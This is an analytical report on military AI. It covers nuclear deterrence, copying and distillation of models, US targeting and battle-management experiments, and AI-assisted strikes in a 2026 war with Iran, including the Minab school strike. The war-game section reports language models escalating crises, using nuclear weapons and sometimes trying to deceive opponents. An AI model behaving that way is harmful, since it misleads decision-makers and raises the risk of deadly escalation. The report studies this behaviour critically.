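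Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, meaning weapons that would survive an attack and could destroy the attacker's cities in return. Aschenbrenner and others believe that superintelligence could eliminate this capability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a later article by Horowitz, describes how even less advanced AI might weaken it. On land, drones could watch mobile missile launchers continuously while software combined their pictures with other intelligence in nearly real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect missile submarines heading for the open ocean. A state that could find all of a rival's weapons at once might be able to destroy them before the rival could fire.

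The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that AGI, which he defines broadly enough to include superintelligence, would not undo the main effects of nuclear weapons. Until 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the greatest harm on the population. With nuclear weapons, it can destroy cities without winning a battle. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose weapons make it quite secure against invasion by any great power even though it has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population.

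He compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one even if it cares less about the prize. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more may outbid a stronger one. AGI might make a country much richer and its drones far better, but neither advantage would let it occupy a rival that could still destroy its cities.

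To escape this situation, a country would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival completely or an almost perfect defence. Fearon doubts that AGI could deliver either. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at nearly the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together under real conditions.

An attack that is very likely to destroy any one weapon may still fail to destroy them all. Suppose a rival has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. Even at 99.9% for each weapon, the chance that at least one survives is nearly one in ten. In practice, failures would not be independent, since a single flaw could ruin the whole attack or a single breakthrough could expose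 every submarine, and the attacker could not know in advance which would happen.

The threatened state can also respond. Fearon suggests more decoys, better encryption, and command systems with no connection to outside networks. If AI made it possible to find submarines anywhere in the oceans, Russia could move its missile submarines to Lake Baikal and the United States could use Lake Superior. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into the other country or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia's concern about American missile defence has already contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo designed to travel very long distances by itself.

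Fearon admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash the people who control the weapons. He thinks sensible policy discussion is impossible if we may imagine any power that physics allows. It is fair to set such powers aside when making policy, but that doesn't show they are impossible. A list of known methods will do little to reassure someone who expects superintelligence to find methods that humans have not thought of.

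His argument is more convincing about real weapons, because a new design must go through production, training and bureaucracy before it can be used to disarm a rival. That delay gives the rival time to respond, if it notices. But countermeasures take time too, and being slow is more dangerous for a state with a small arsenal. Fearon accepts that the scramble to restore deterrence could be expensive and dangerous. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage add in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if no such strike were possible. As in the missile gap, leaders would act on a perceived lead, even if it weren't real. A great power therefore has good reason to keep its nuclear forces secure, whether or not it decides to race.

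A lead in military AI could be decisive in a regional war even if nuclear weapons stop its holder from imposing its will on another great power. Fearon thinks that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, if China developed it before the United States did. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance makes them easier to hit.

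### How AI leaks

A lead also loses value when rivals can copy the technology behind it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, May 2026) argues that knowledge about AI leaks so readily that racing ahead often helps competitors catch up. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, an open model from Meta. Meta in turn reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

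A rival can sometimes learn a great deal just from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to spend extra computing time reasoning before it answered. The company revealed little about its methods, but other laboratories learned that the approach was worth investing in. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in a similar way. Soviet scientists had likewise learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that a fission bomb worked, but they needed four years to test their own.

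Distillation is a more direct form of copying. The new model is trained on a stronger model's answers, so it doesn't have to find every pattern in raw data. The owner of the stronger model can therefore lose much of its advantage even if it keeps the model's inner workings secret. Arbel and Tokson report that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly called itself ChatGPT. They also cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

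Elbaum describes a 2023 experiment in which Stanford researchers used distillation to produce a model that followed instructions well for $600, compared with the $82,000 it cost to train Meta's Llama. But they started from a Llama model that Meta had already trained, so the $600 paid only for the last step. A Chinese company that wants to distil a frontier model still needs a good model of its own to start from, and computers to run the result for millions of users or thousands of drones.

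Elbaum blames distillation for much of the narrowing between American and Chinese models. On Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, the gap between the two countries' best models fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% in the 2026 edition of Stanford's *AI Index*. These votes don't measure how well a model plans a campaign or finds weaknesses in a network, so the military gap could be wider or narrower.

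To preserve some of the advantage, Elbaum wants the Pentagon to station liaison officers inside AI companies and to get exclusive use of important new models for a period before their public release. Hegseth's 30-day deadline starts only once a model is public, when rivals can query it too. Elbaum's plan would probably slow distillation, but companies would lose sales while they waited, and it would not address theft. Arbel and Tokson point out that models sit in private data centres, which are easier targets than classified government sites, and that at least one major AI company has already lost data in a breach.

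Some technological leads last. The United States has kept its advantage in stealth aircraft for decades, and very few companies have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. Both depend on expensive factories and on skills that workers learn by doing and that nobody can copy from a published paper. Leads should be easiest to keep in the parts of military AI that resemble these, such as chipmaking and the mass production of drones, and are likely to be shorter in the models themselves.

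### A race with no finish line

Arbel and Tokson also object that the military AI race, unlike the space race, has no finish line, so a rival that is behind this year can try again next year. They conclude that a state could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted. Politicians who talk about winning rarely say they mean any of these. If Fearon is right, none of them is open to a state whose rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

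The best argument that a short lead could matter is the one Aschenbrenner relies on, that AI could begin to improve itself and make the lead huge. Arbel and Tokson are sceptical, because returns usually diminish as a technology develops and because progress would still depend on chips, factories and electricity, where China has strengths. They expect rivals to close the gap once the rivals' own systems start to improve themselves.

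That conclusion may be hasty, because a lead of the same length gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose a rival is always four months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.26 times as capable as the rival's. If self-improvement makes capability double every month, they are 16 times as capable. Diminishing returns would shrink the ratio again, and nobody knows when they would set in.

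Even a sixteenfold advantage would be decisive only if the leader could turn it into military power within those four months. Software might be ready in that time, and a cyberattack on an unprepared enemy could do great damage. New missiles, drones or submarine sensors would take longer, because people or robots would have to build them and commanders would have to learn to use them. A short lead is therefore most dangerous where software alone can do the harm. Governments can reduce that danger now by disconnecting their most important military systems from outside networks.

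## What experiments and exercises show about military AI

Combat rarely gives a clean measure of what AI adds, because nobody fights the same battle both with and without it. Exercises can measure this better, since organisers can give people and software the same problem, time them both and have experts mark the answers. The best-known results come from the American armed forces, which have tested AI at finding targets, planning attacks and flying fighters.

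### Twenty people and two thousand

Scarlet Dragon is a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. According to the U.S. Department of War, it began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise, and the corps now holds it three times a year. Soldiers practise the whole kill chain, including deciding which targets they may lawfully attack, and in the later stages they fire live rounds at practice targets. They use Maven Smart System, which American forces later used in the Iran war.

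*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war cell that handled urgent targets, which is widely seen as the most efficient targeting cell in American military history. The corps used about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 for the 2003 cell.

The simple formula for a force multiplier gives 100 here, but Probasco offers no data to support it. Her study, for Georgetown's CSET, describes how the army and its suppliers built the system. Her team interviewed people involved in the work and attended one development exercise, in June 2023. She doesn't say whether "performance" means targets per hour, minutes per target or accuracy, and the two cells never worked on the same targets. She writes that the older cell "benefitted from" its 2,000 staff, a number that might include people who spent only part of their time on urgent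 targets. The 20 do not appear to include the company engineers who worked alongside the soldiers. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity gains, but it is quoting Probasco and adds no new measurement.

Much of the gain probably came from moving data around more easily. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same analysts could do about 33 times as much analysis, even without image recognition. Cukor has a stake in the project and his percentages are a rough estimate, but Probasco's description supports the same conclusion. Before Maven, the army units that coordinate artillery had no easy access to satellite images and handled requests to fire manually, so good ordinary software would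 have helped them too.

The image recognition was less dependable. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm got worse when the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. At other times they switched algorithms off because accuracy had fallen. Army leaders nevertheless hope that firing units will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike and which to dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

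### Battle plans in seconds

The US Air Force has run more direct comparisons since 2025, in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Each two-week experiment takes place in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Programmers, mostly from private companies, write AI tools for one task done by air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Battle managers then try the tools in a simulated war. In May 2026 the Air Force combined three of these tasks in a larger experiment called MASH.

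| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, spring 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Seven times faster with AI | Errors similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for each target | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Errors similar to people's overall |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a sequence of actions and the support it needs | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans usable, against 48% of people's |
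| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks together | Five or six jobs in the time of one, according to one captain | No scores published |

In the first experiment, a mixed staff of American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software (Edwards, 2025, *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*). They dealt with twice as many problems the second time and found three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. But people usually do better at a task the second time. The Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the software by having half the teams use AI in the first run instead.

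The size of the speed-up in the second experiment depends on what one counts. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compares plans per minute and gets a factor of 400. The time to produce a batch of plans fell by a factor of 120. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, spoke of recommendations "sixteen-fold faster" in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). None of these figures includes the time a person needs to check the plans. If an officer spent one minute checking each of ten plans, the whole job would take about ten minutes instead of 16 and produce ten plans rather than three.

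Checking is necessary because some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who reported the results, said the mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). One tool's recommendations were valid only about 70% of the time, though a single fix would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, about 1,800 of every 6,000 solutions would be bad. Even an error rate as low as a person's is less reassuring when software makes recommendations far faster than anyone can read them.

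The third experiment gives the best evidence for AI, because the software was faster and more accurate. Seven teams built tools, and American, Canadian and British operators took part (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, which are false statements that language models sometimes make up.

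The comparison still favours the software. The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the human operators overall. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One operator had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of instructions and weapons data, which people tended to forget under pressure, while the best software retained it. The company with the winning tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written instructions beforehand. In a war, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed.

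Ohlund's choice of unfamiliar problems is defensible because real wars are full of them, and tired officers forget things in real headquarters too. A tool that helps inexperienced staff cope would be useful even if it did little for experts. But the published accounts do not give the number of participants or plans, so it is hard to tell how much chance affected the 48%.

Writing possible plans is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force's model requires to produce a plan that units can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, making one instantaneous would save at most 8% of the time. Ohlund described writing possible plans as "just one small portion of the larger apparatus" in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, and he told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

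MASH was a step towards covering more of the process. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia as saying that one job had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six. His team had also had a week's practice, and nobody has published how many of the answers were right. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that analysis was still under way, with early signs of faster decisions. Henley's account of a later sprint, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or accuracy. In it, Ohlund says the programme is moving on to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Success at those would be harder to score, but it would be better evidence that AI can help with command.

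### Fighters flown by software

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which programs from eight companies fought simulated dogfights, or close-range air battles. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 (DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020)). Only one pilot took part, in a virtual-reality simulator. The program also had perfect information about both aircraft, which an Air Force instructor quoted by Aviation Today (2020) said never happens in combat. Dan Javorsek, who ran the contest, said the AI had won "in this limited environment".

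Later tests removed some of that help. The X-62A is an F-16 modified so that software can fly it, with pilots on board for safety. In 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a human-flown F-16. The next year the X-62A carried Frank Kendall, then air force secretary, as it chased a human-flown jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). DARPA (2026) says the X-62A flights proved that AI can fly a fighter in a dogfight. It gives no score against human pilots, so the flights don't show that the software is better than they are.

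The X-62A tests of April 2026 addressed the objection about perfect information. Software using a real infrared sensor guided the aircraft through 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). An intercept brings a fighter into position but does not include shooting down the target. The published accounts do not compare the software with a pilot doing the same task. A training jet in a planned test is also much easier to catch than an enemy using flares and cloud to hide.

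By July 2026 the Air Force was flying ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets the pilot hand control to AI by flipping a switch. The kit doesn't change the aircraft's core software, so the Air Force may be able to spread the technology without waiting for a new fighter. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights within visual range as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. At longer range, a pilot has to decide which radar contacts are hostile, when to fire and whether to trust uncertain data. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who led the DARPA programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs in the confusion of war.

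AI could be useful in combat aircraft without outflying human pilots. A commander could risk an uncrewed aircraft on missions too dangerous for a pilot, and could replace it without spending years training a new pilot. That advantage depends on how much the aircraft cost and how many of them factories can build, which a dogfight does not test.

### Judgement in a simulated crisis

Flying and planning tests reward quick, correct answers to fairly clear questions, but a government in a crisis has to judge what its opponent wants and when to stop. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five language models on that task in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, one model played eight fictional countries and chose their actions, which ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that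 were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

The study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have been more cautious. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models play it separately. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. When a model simulated a whole team, describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made little difference. The simulated discussions also had implausibly little disagreement, so a planning staff that relied on such a model might miss objections it needed to consider.

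Those models are now old, but more capable ones have not been reliably peaceful. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models reasoned at length about what the other side believed and sometimes tried to deceive it. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model chose to give way. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when the game had a deadline.

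Payne's games do not predict what a government would do, because the models faced no real losses and chose from a fixed menu of moves in scenarios designed to be tense. Human players also take risks in war games that they might not take in office, and the newest models may behave differently. But the effect of the deadline is worrying for anyone who wants AI mainly to speed up decisions. It also casts some doubt on Kreps's hope that governments could use advanced AI to rehearse a crisis before acting, because a forecast from these models could lead each side to expect more aggression than the other intended.

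### Tests of hacking ability

Governments also test whether frontier models can attack computers. They usually give a model isolated puzzles or a practice network and record how far it gets without help. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Models have become much stronger since that report. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in 2025 that the best American models it tested clearly outperformed DeepSeek's best on cyber tasks.

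These tests measure a real military skill more directly than a mock battle does, because code that works on a practice network can often work on a similar real one. But a real network may be harder to break into if, unlike the practice one, it has defenders who watch for intruders and can use the same models to find and repair weak points first. Breaking in is also only the first step of a military operation. An attacker who shuts down a port for a day gains little unless other forces are ready to exploit the delay.

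### What changes when the enemy takes part

The main thing missing from most of these tests is an opponent who is free to deceive or disrupt the system. Organisers of a targeting exercise choose the targets and know what they look like. An enemy can put up decoys, paint vehicles differently, jam the satellite link or feed the system false data. Soldiers in Scarlet Dragon could call on the developers when the weather made an algorithm perform poorly. An enemy would try to make it perform poorly, keep changing its methods, and attack the network the soldiers need to get the algorithm fixed.

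The people who run the tests also tend to have a stake in the results. Ohlund's team developed the decision-making model that DASH is based on, helps run the experiments and announces the results. Lockheed Martin makes both the infrared pod and the AI that flew the X-62A's intercepts. The Pentagon may also not be making full use of the lessons it collects. CSIS cites an official audit from April 2025 that found "limited awareness" of those lessons across the Pentagon's programme to connect the forces' command systems.

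Exercises can also understate how well AI will perform. The DASH teams had only two weeks to write their software, and the operators had little time to learn it. A tool that a unit has used for a year, with the unit's own data, might do much better.

Software can produce options for well-defined staff work much faster than people can, and this is the finding most likely to hold up in war. The Air Force found it in several experiments with different tasks, and the speed gaps in the second and third are too big for practice alone to explain. The evidence that the software's plans are also better is weaker, because it comes mainly from the best tool in one experiment. Probasco's comparison is good evidence that a small team can run a large targeting process, but not that AI multiplied the team's output by 100. Nothing in the crisis games suggests that faster advice will also be wiser.

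None of these experiments tested whether AI changes who wins. In Lohn's terms, they show an advantage but leave out how the enemy would respond and how the advantage would lead to victory. The Air Force could test both by letting an opposing team use decoys, jamming and its own AI, and then recording which side completed its mission and what it lost. It would also need to repeat the exercise after the opposing team had seen how the software worked.

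## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help choose and strike targets. The 18th Airborne Corps had practised with the software in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, but in the war the enemy could hide, move and shoot back. The campaign is the best evidence yet of what such software does for a great power at war, though most of the figures come from the Pentagon or Palantir, which both have an interest in the software's success.

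### From data to strike

The Maven Smart System puts information from many sources on one map and lets staff plan and order strikes from the same screen. CSIS has pieced together how it works from official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

| Step in the kill chain | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents | Decide what to watch |
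| Find targets | Image-recognition models put a yellow box around possible targets | Confirm or correct the labels |
| Match weapons to targets | Ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Choose one |
| Order the strike | Sends the order from the same screen | Authorise the strike or refer it to a superior |
| Assess the damage | Shows live pictures of the site and helps to process damage reports | Decide whether to strike again |

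US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to the system by 2024 and has added more since. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says staff used to need eight or nine systems for the same work and moved information between them by hand.

People have to check the labels because image recognition makes many mistakes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather its accuracy fell below 30%. The models have probably improved since then, but the Pentagon has not published newer scores. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that militaries also use AI tools to estimate how many civilians a strike might harm. The accuracy of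 these estimates depends on the information about who is inside the targeted building.

The system gained language models in late 2024, when Palantir connected Anthropic's Claude to it. Staff can use them to ask questions in ordinary English, search documents they have uploaded and request possible plans. Sean Batir, Maven's former chief technology officer at the US agency for satellite intelligence, told Manson that the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from image recognition.

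Accounts differ on how close the language model comes to choosing targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use it to list targets by type, rank them by importance and produce new lists after each round of damage reports, within minutes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Both descriptions could be accurate if an officer must approve each point of interest before it becomes a target. The model's influence over target selection would then depend heavily on how closely the officer checks each one.

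The most specific example from the war is a routine intelligence task. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command, told Congress that his troops used AI "bots" to turn top secret intelligence into a version with a lower classification within seconds, so that they could share it with drone operators, according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Preparing such versions is normally slow, so a tool like this could save a lot of time even if it doesn't identify targets.

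### The pace of the campaign

The best-known figure from the war is that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Weapons of 'Epic Fury'* traces it to a CENTCOM statement of 1 March. The later totals also come from CENTCOM. Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* gives the count at about 100 hours. The 13-day and 29-day totals are in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026), and the last is in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April. The table calculates the daily pace from these totals.

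| Period | Total by the end | Targets per day during the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Rest of the first 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | About 320 |
| To day 13 | About 6,000 | About 450 |
| Days 14 to 29 | More than 11,000 | About 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | More than 13,000 | About 220 |

The daily figures are rough because CENTCOM rounds its totals, but they are consistent with the 300 to 500 targets a day that CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reported. The first day's pace was exceptional, and by early April the daily rate had fallen to less than a quarter of it.

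CENTCOM's fact sheets don't define "target". Gulf News lists individual launchers and radars as well as whole command centres, so a base with five launchers might count once or five times. The totals also include everything American forces struck, whether or not they destroyed it.

CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven Smart System, but gives no source for that comparison. An anonymous official quoted in Manson's book says image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster, which would be 50 times faster overall. No published measurements support either figure, and the campaign did not need nearly that much speed. It struck about 42 targets an hour at its fastest and averaged about 14 an hour over the first 38 days. Even allowing for targets that soldiers dismiss, that is far below the 1,000 decisions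 an hour that army leaders hoped for in Scarlet Dragon.

In a video released on 11 March and quoted by DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that AI tools can finish in seconds work that "used to take hours and sometimes even days". He had just been talking about sifting through data, and he added that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He didn't say that the whole kill chain takes seconds, which would be impossible for most strikes because a cruise missile alone needs many minutes to reach its target.

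Others have made broader claims. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had helped to "compress targeting timelines from days into seconds". He also put the time needed to synchronise targeting at "weeks to hours". The two figures may refer to different steps, but Stanley doesn't specify which. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Palantir's Alex Karp has said a system that cuts the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when AFP, Pigman's news agency, asked how Maven had performed in the war.

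Palantir's user figures also look generous. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and the company says the number has doubled every six months. CSIS infers from this that it had about 80,000 by May 2026. Stanley's figure that month was just over 50,000. That is still fast growth, and it shows that many officers find the system worth using.

### What else made the strikes possible

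American planners began the war with a long list of targets. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this particular set of targets, the U.S. Department of War reported. The 1,000 targets of the first day are therefore weak evidence of how quickly AI can find targets during a war. Analysts may well have used Maven to prepare the list too, but they had months to do it, so speed mattered much less.

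The United States had also assembled its largest air force in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By day 29 it had made more than 11,000 combat flights and struck more than 11,000 targets, or about one target per flight. The ratio is only a rough guide, because one aircraft can hit several targets, and ships and ground launchers also fired missiles. But it suggests that the campaign could not have gone much faster without more aircraft, however quickly staff picked targets.

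The supply of munitions was another limit. *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) estimates that the American-led coalition used about 5,197 munitions of 35 types in four days, and that replacing them would cost $10 billion to $16 billion. Replacing some types would take more than four months. American forces then switched mainly to cheaper, short-range weapons, which CSIS says greatly reduced the daily cost. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* puts the total cost at $11.3 billion by day 6 and $16.5 billion by day 12, so the daily average fell from about $1.9 billion in the first six days to less than $0.9 billion in the next six.

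Short-range weapons are practical only if aircraft can get close, and Iran's air defences did little to stop them. Cooper described strikes by B-1 and B-2 bombers in the first 100 hours as uncontested, according to Defence Blog's *CENTCOM reports B-52 strikes on Iranian missile sites*. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* (2026), which summarises the CSIS analysis, attributes the steady pace to cheap munitions and control of the air. AI may have helped to win that control. The White House counted more than 1,500 air defence sites among the targets of the first 38 days, and using software to find them sooner would have made every later flight safer. Against China, which has far stronger defences, an air force with the same software could not fly as freely.

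A worked example shows why a large gain at one step may do little for the whole cycle. Suppose it takes 90 minutes to find a missile launcher, hit it and check the result. Finding it and choosing a weapon take 30 of those minutes, and approval, flight and damage assessment take the other 60. If software makes the first part ten times faster, it takes three minutes instead of 30, and the whole cycle takes 63 minutes instead of 90. The general formula is:

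overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share + share ÷ factor)

Making one third of the cycle ten times faster makes the whole cycle about 1.4 times faster. Even if that third took no time at all, the whole cycle would be only 1.5 times faster. To make the whole cycle ten times faster, software would have to speed up at least 90% of it.

A 1.4-fold speedup can still be valuable against mobile targets. A launcher that drives away after 75 minutes would escape the slower cycle but not the faster one. Saving 27 minutes would rarely matter against fixed targets such as factories and headquarters.

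The scarcest resource limits the number of targets struck per day. If staff can prepare 1,000 targets a day but aircraft can strike only 400, preparing 2,000 does not increase the number struck. Before Maven, preparation may have been the limit, because analysts spent most of their time gathering data. In that case, the software would have raised the pace until aircraft and munitions became the limit. It would also have let a smaller staff do the work, as in Scarlet Dragon.

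RUSI's analysts think that American forces have never carried out precision strikes at this rate, and that AI seems to have made it possible. They may be right, since planners had to keep up several hundred strikes a day for weeks after the first day. But American forces also had a prepared target list and a very large air force, and faced a weak opponent in the air, and nobody has fought the same campaign without Maven for comparison. The Pentagon could help separate these causes by publishing how many of the 13,000 targets its staff found after the war began, and how long each took from first detection to strike.

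### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most other counts range from 156 to 175, and most of the dead were children.

The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that satellite images show the school and the base separated in 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike and traced it to outdated intelligence.

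Much of the argument since then has been about AI, which could have contributed in several ways. An image-recognition model could have mistaken a school for a military building, but no published evidence points to that. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites people who blamed human reviewers and old data.

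Maven may instead have passed on a mistake in a database. Klare considers AI's role unclear but cites a preliminary CENTCOM assessment that the site was on an AI-generated target list and that people had not adequately supervised its addition. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which also draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that the target databases were flawed and that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. If these accounts are right, the software worked as designed but used false information. RUSI's analysts consider that a human error, although they think AI tools were almost certainly involved somewhere in preparing the strike.

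Haste is a third possible link. In July three people told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's target-development software had built-in alerts. By this account, people overrode the software's warning about the old intelligence.

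Burak Oktenli argues in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* that the speed of the campaign removed the point at which someone would have checked the data. He contrasts it with the American raid on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, when seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large bombs in about 25 minutes and planners had confirmed beforehand which weapon would hit each target. He accepts that a few sites watched for years are easier to check than a list of thousands. His explanation is an inference, and Caine's account of the planning counts against it. If the school was on a list that planners had refined for months before the war, they had time to check it and still didn't. Forces without modern AI have made the same kind of mistake, as when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

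AI might also have prevented the strike. Semafor notes that someone comparing old and new satellite images could have seen the added walls and separate entrance. Software is well suited to making such comparisons for thousands of sites, and some experts cited by The Decoder want automatic checks against public maps. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent such harm "so they don't get them". Before the war, Hegseth had drastically cut the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental strikes on civilians, according to *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (The Public's Radio).

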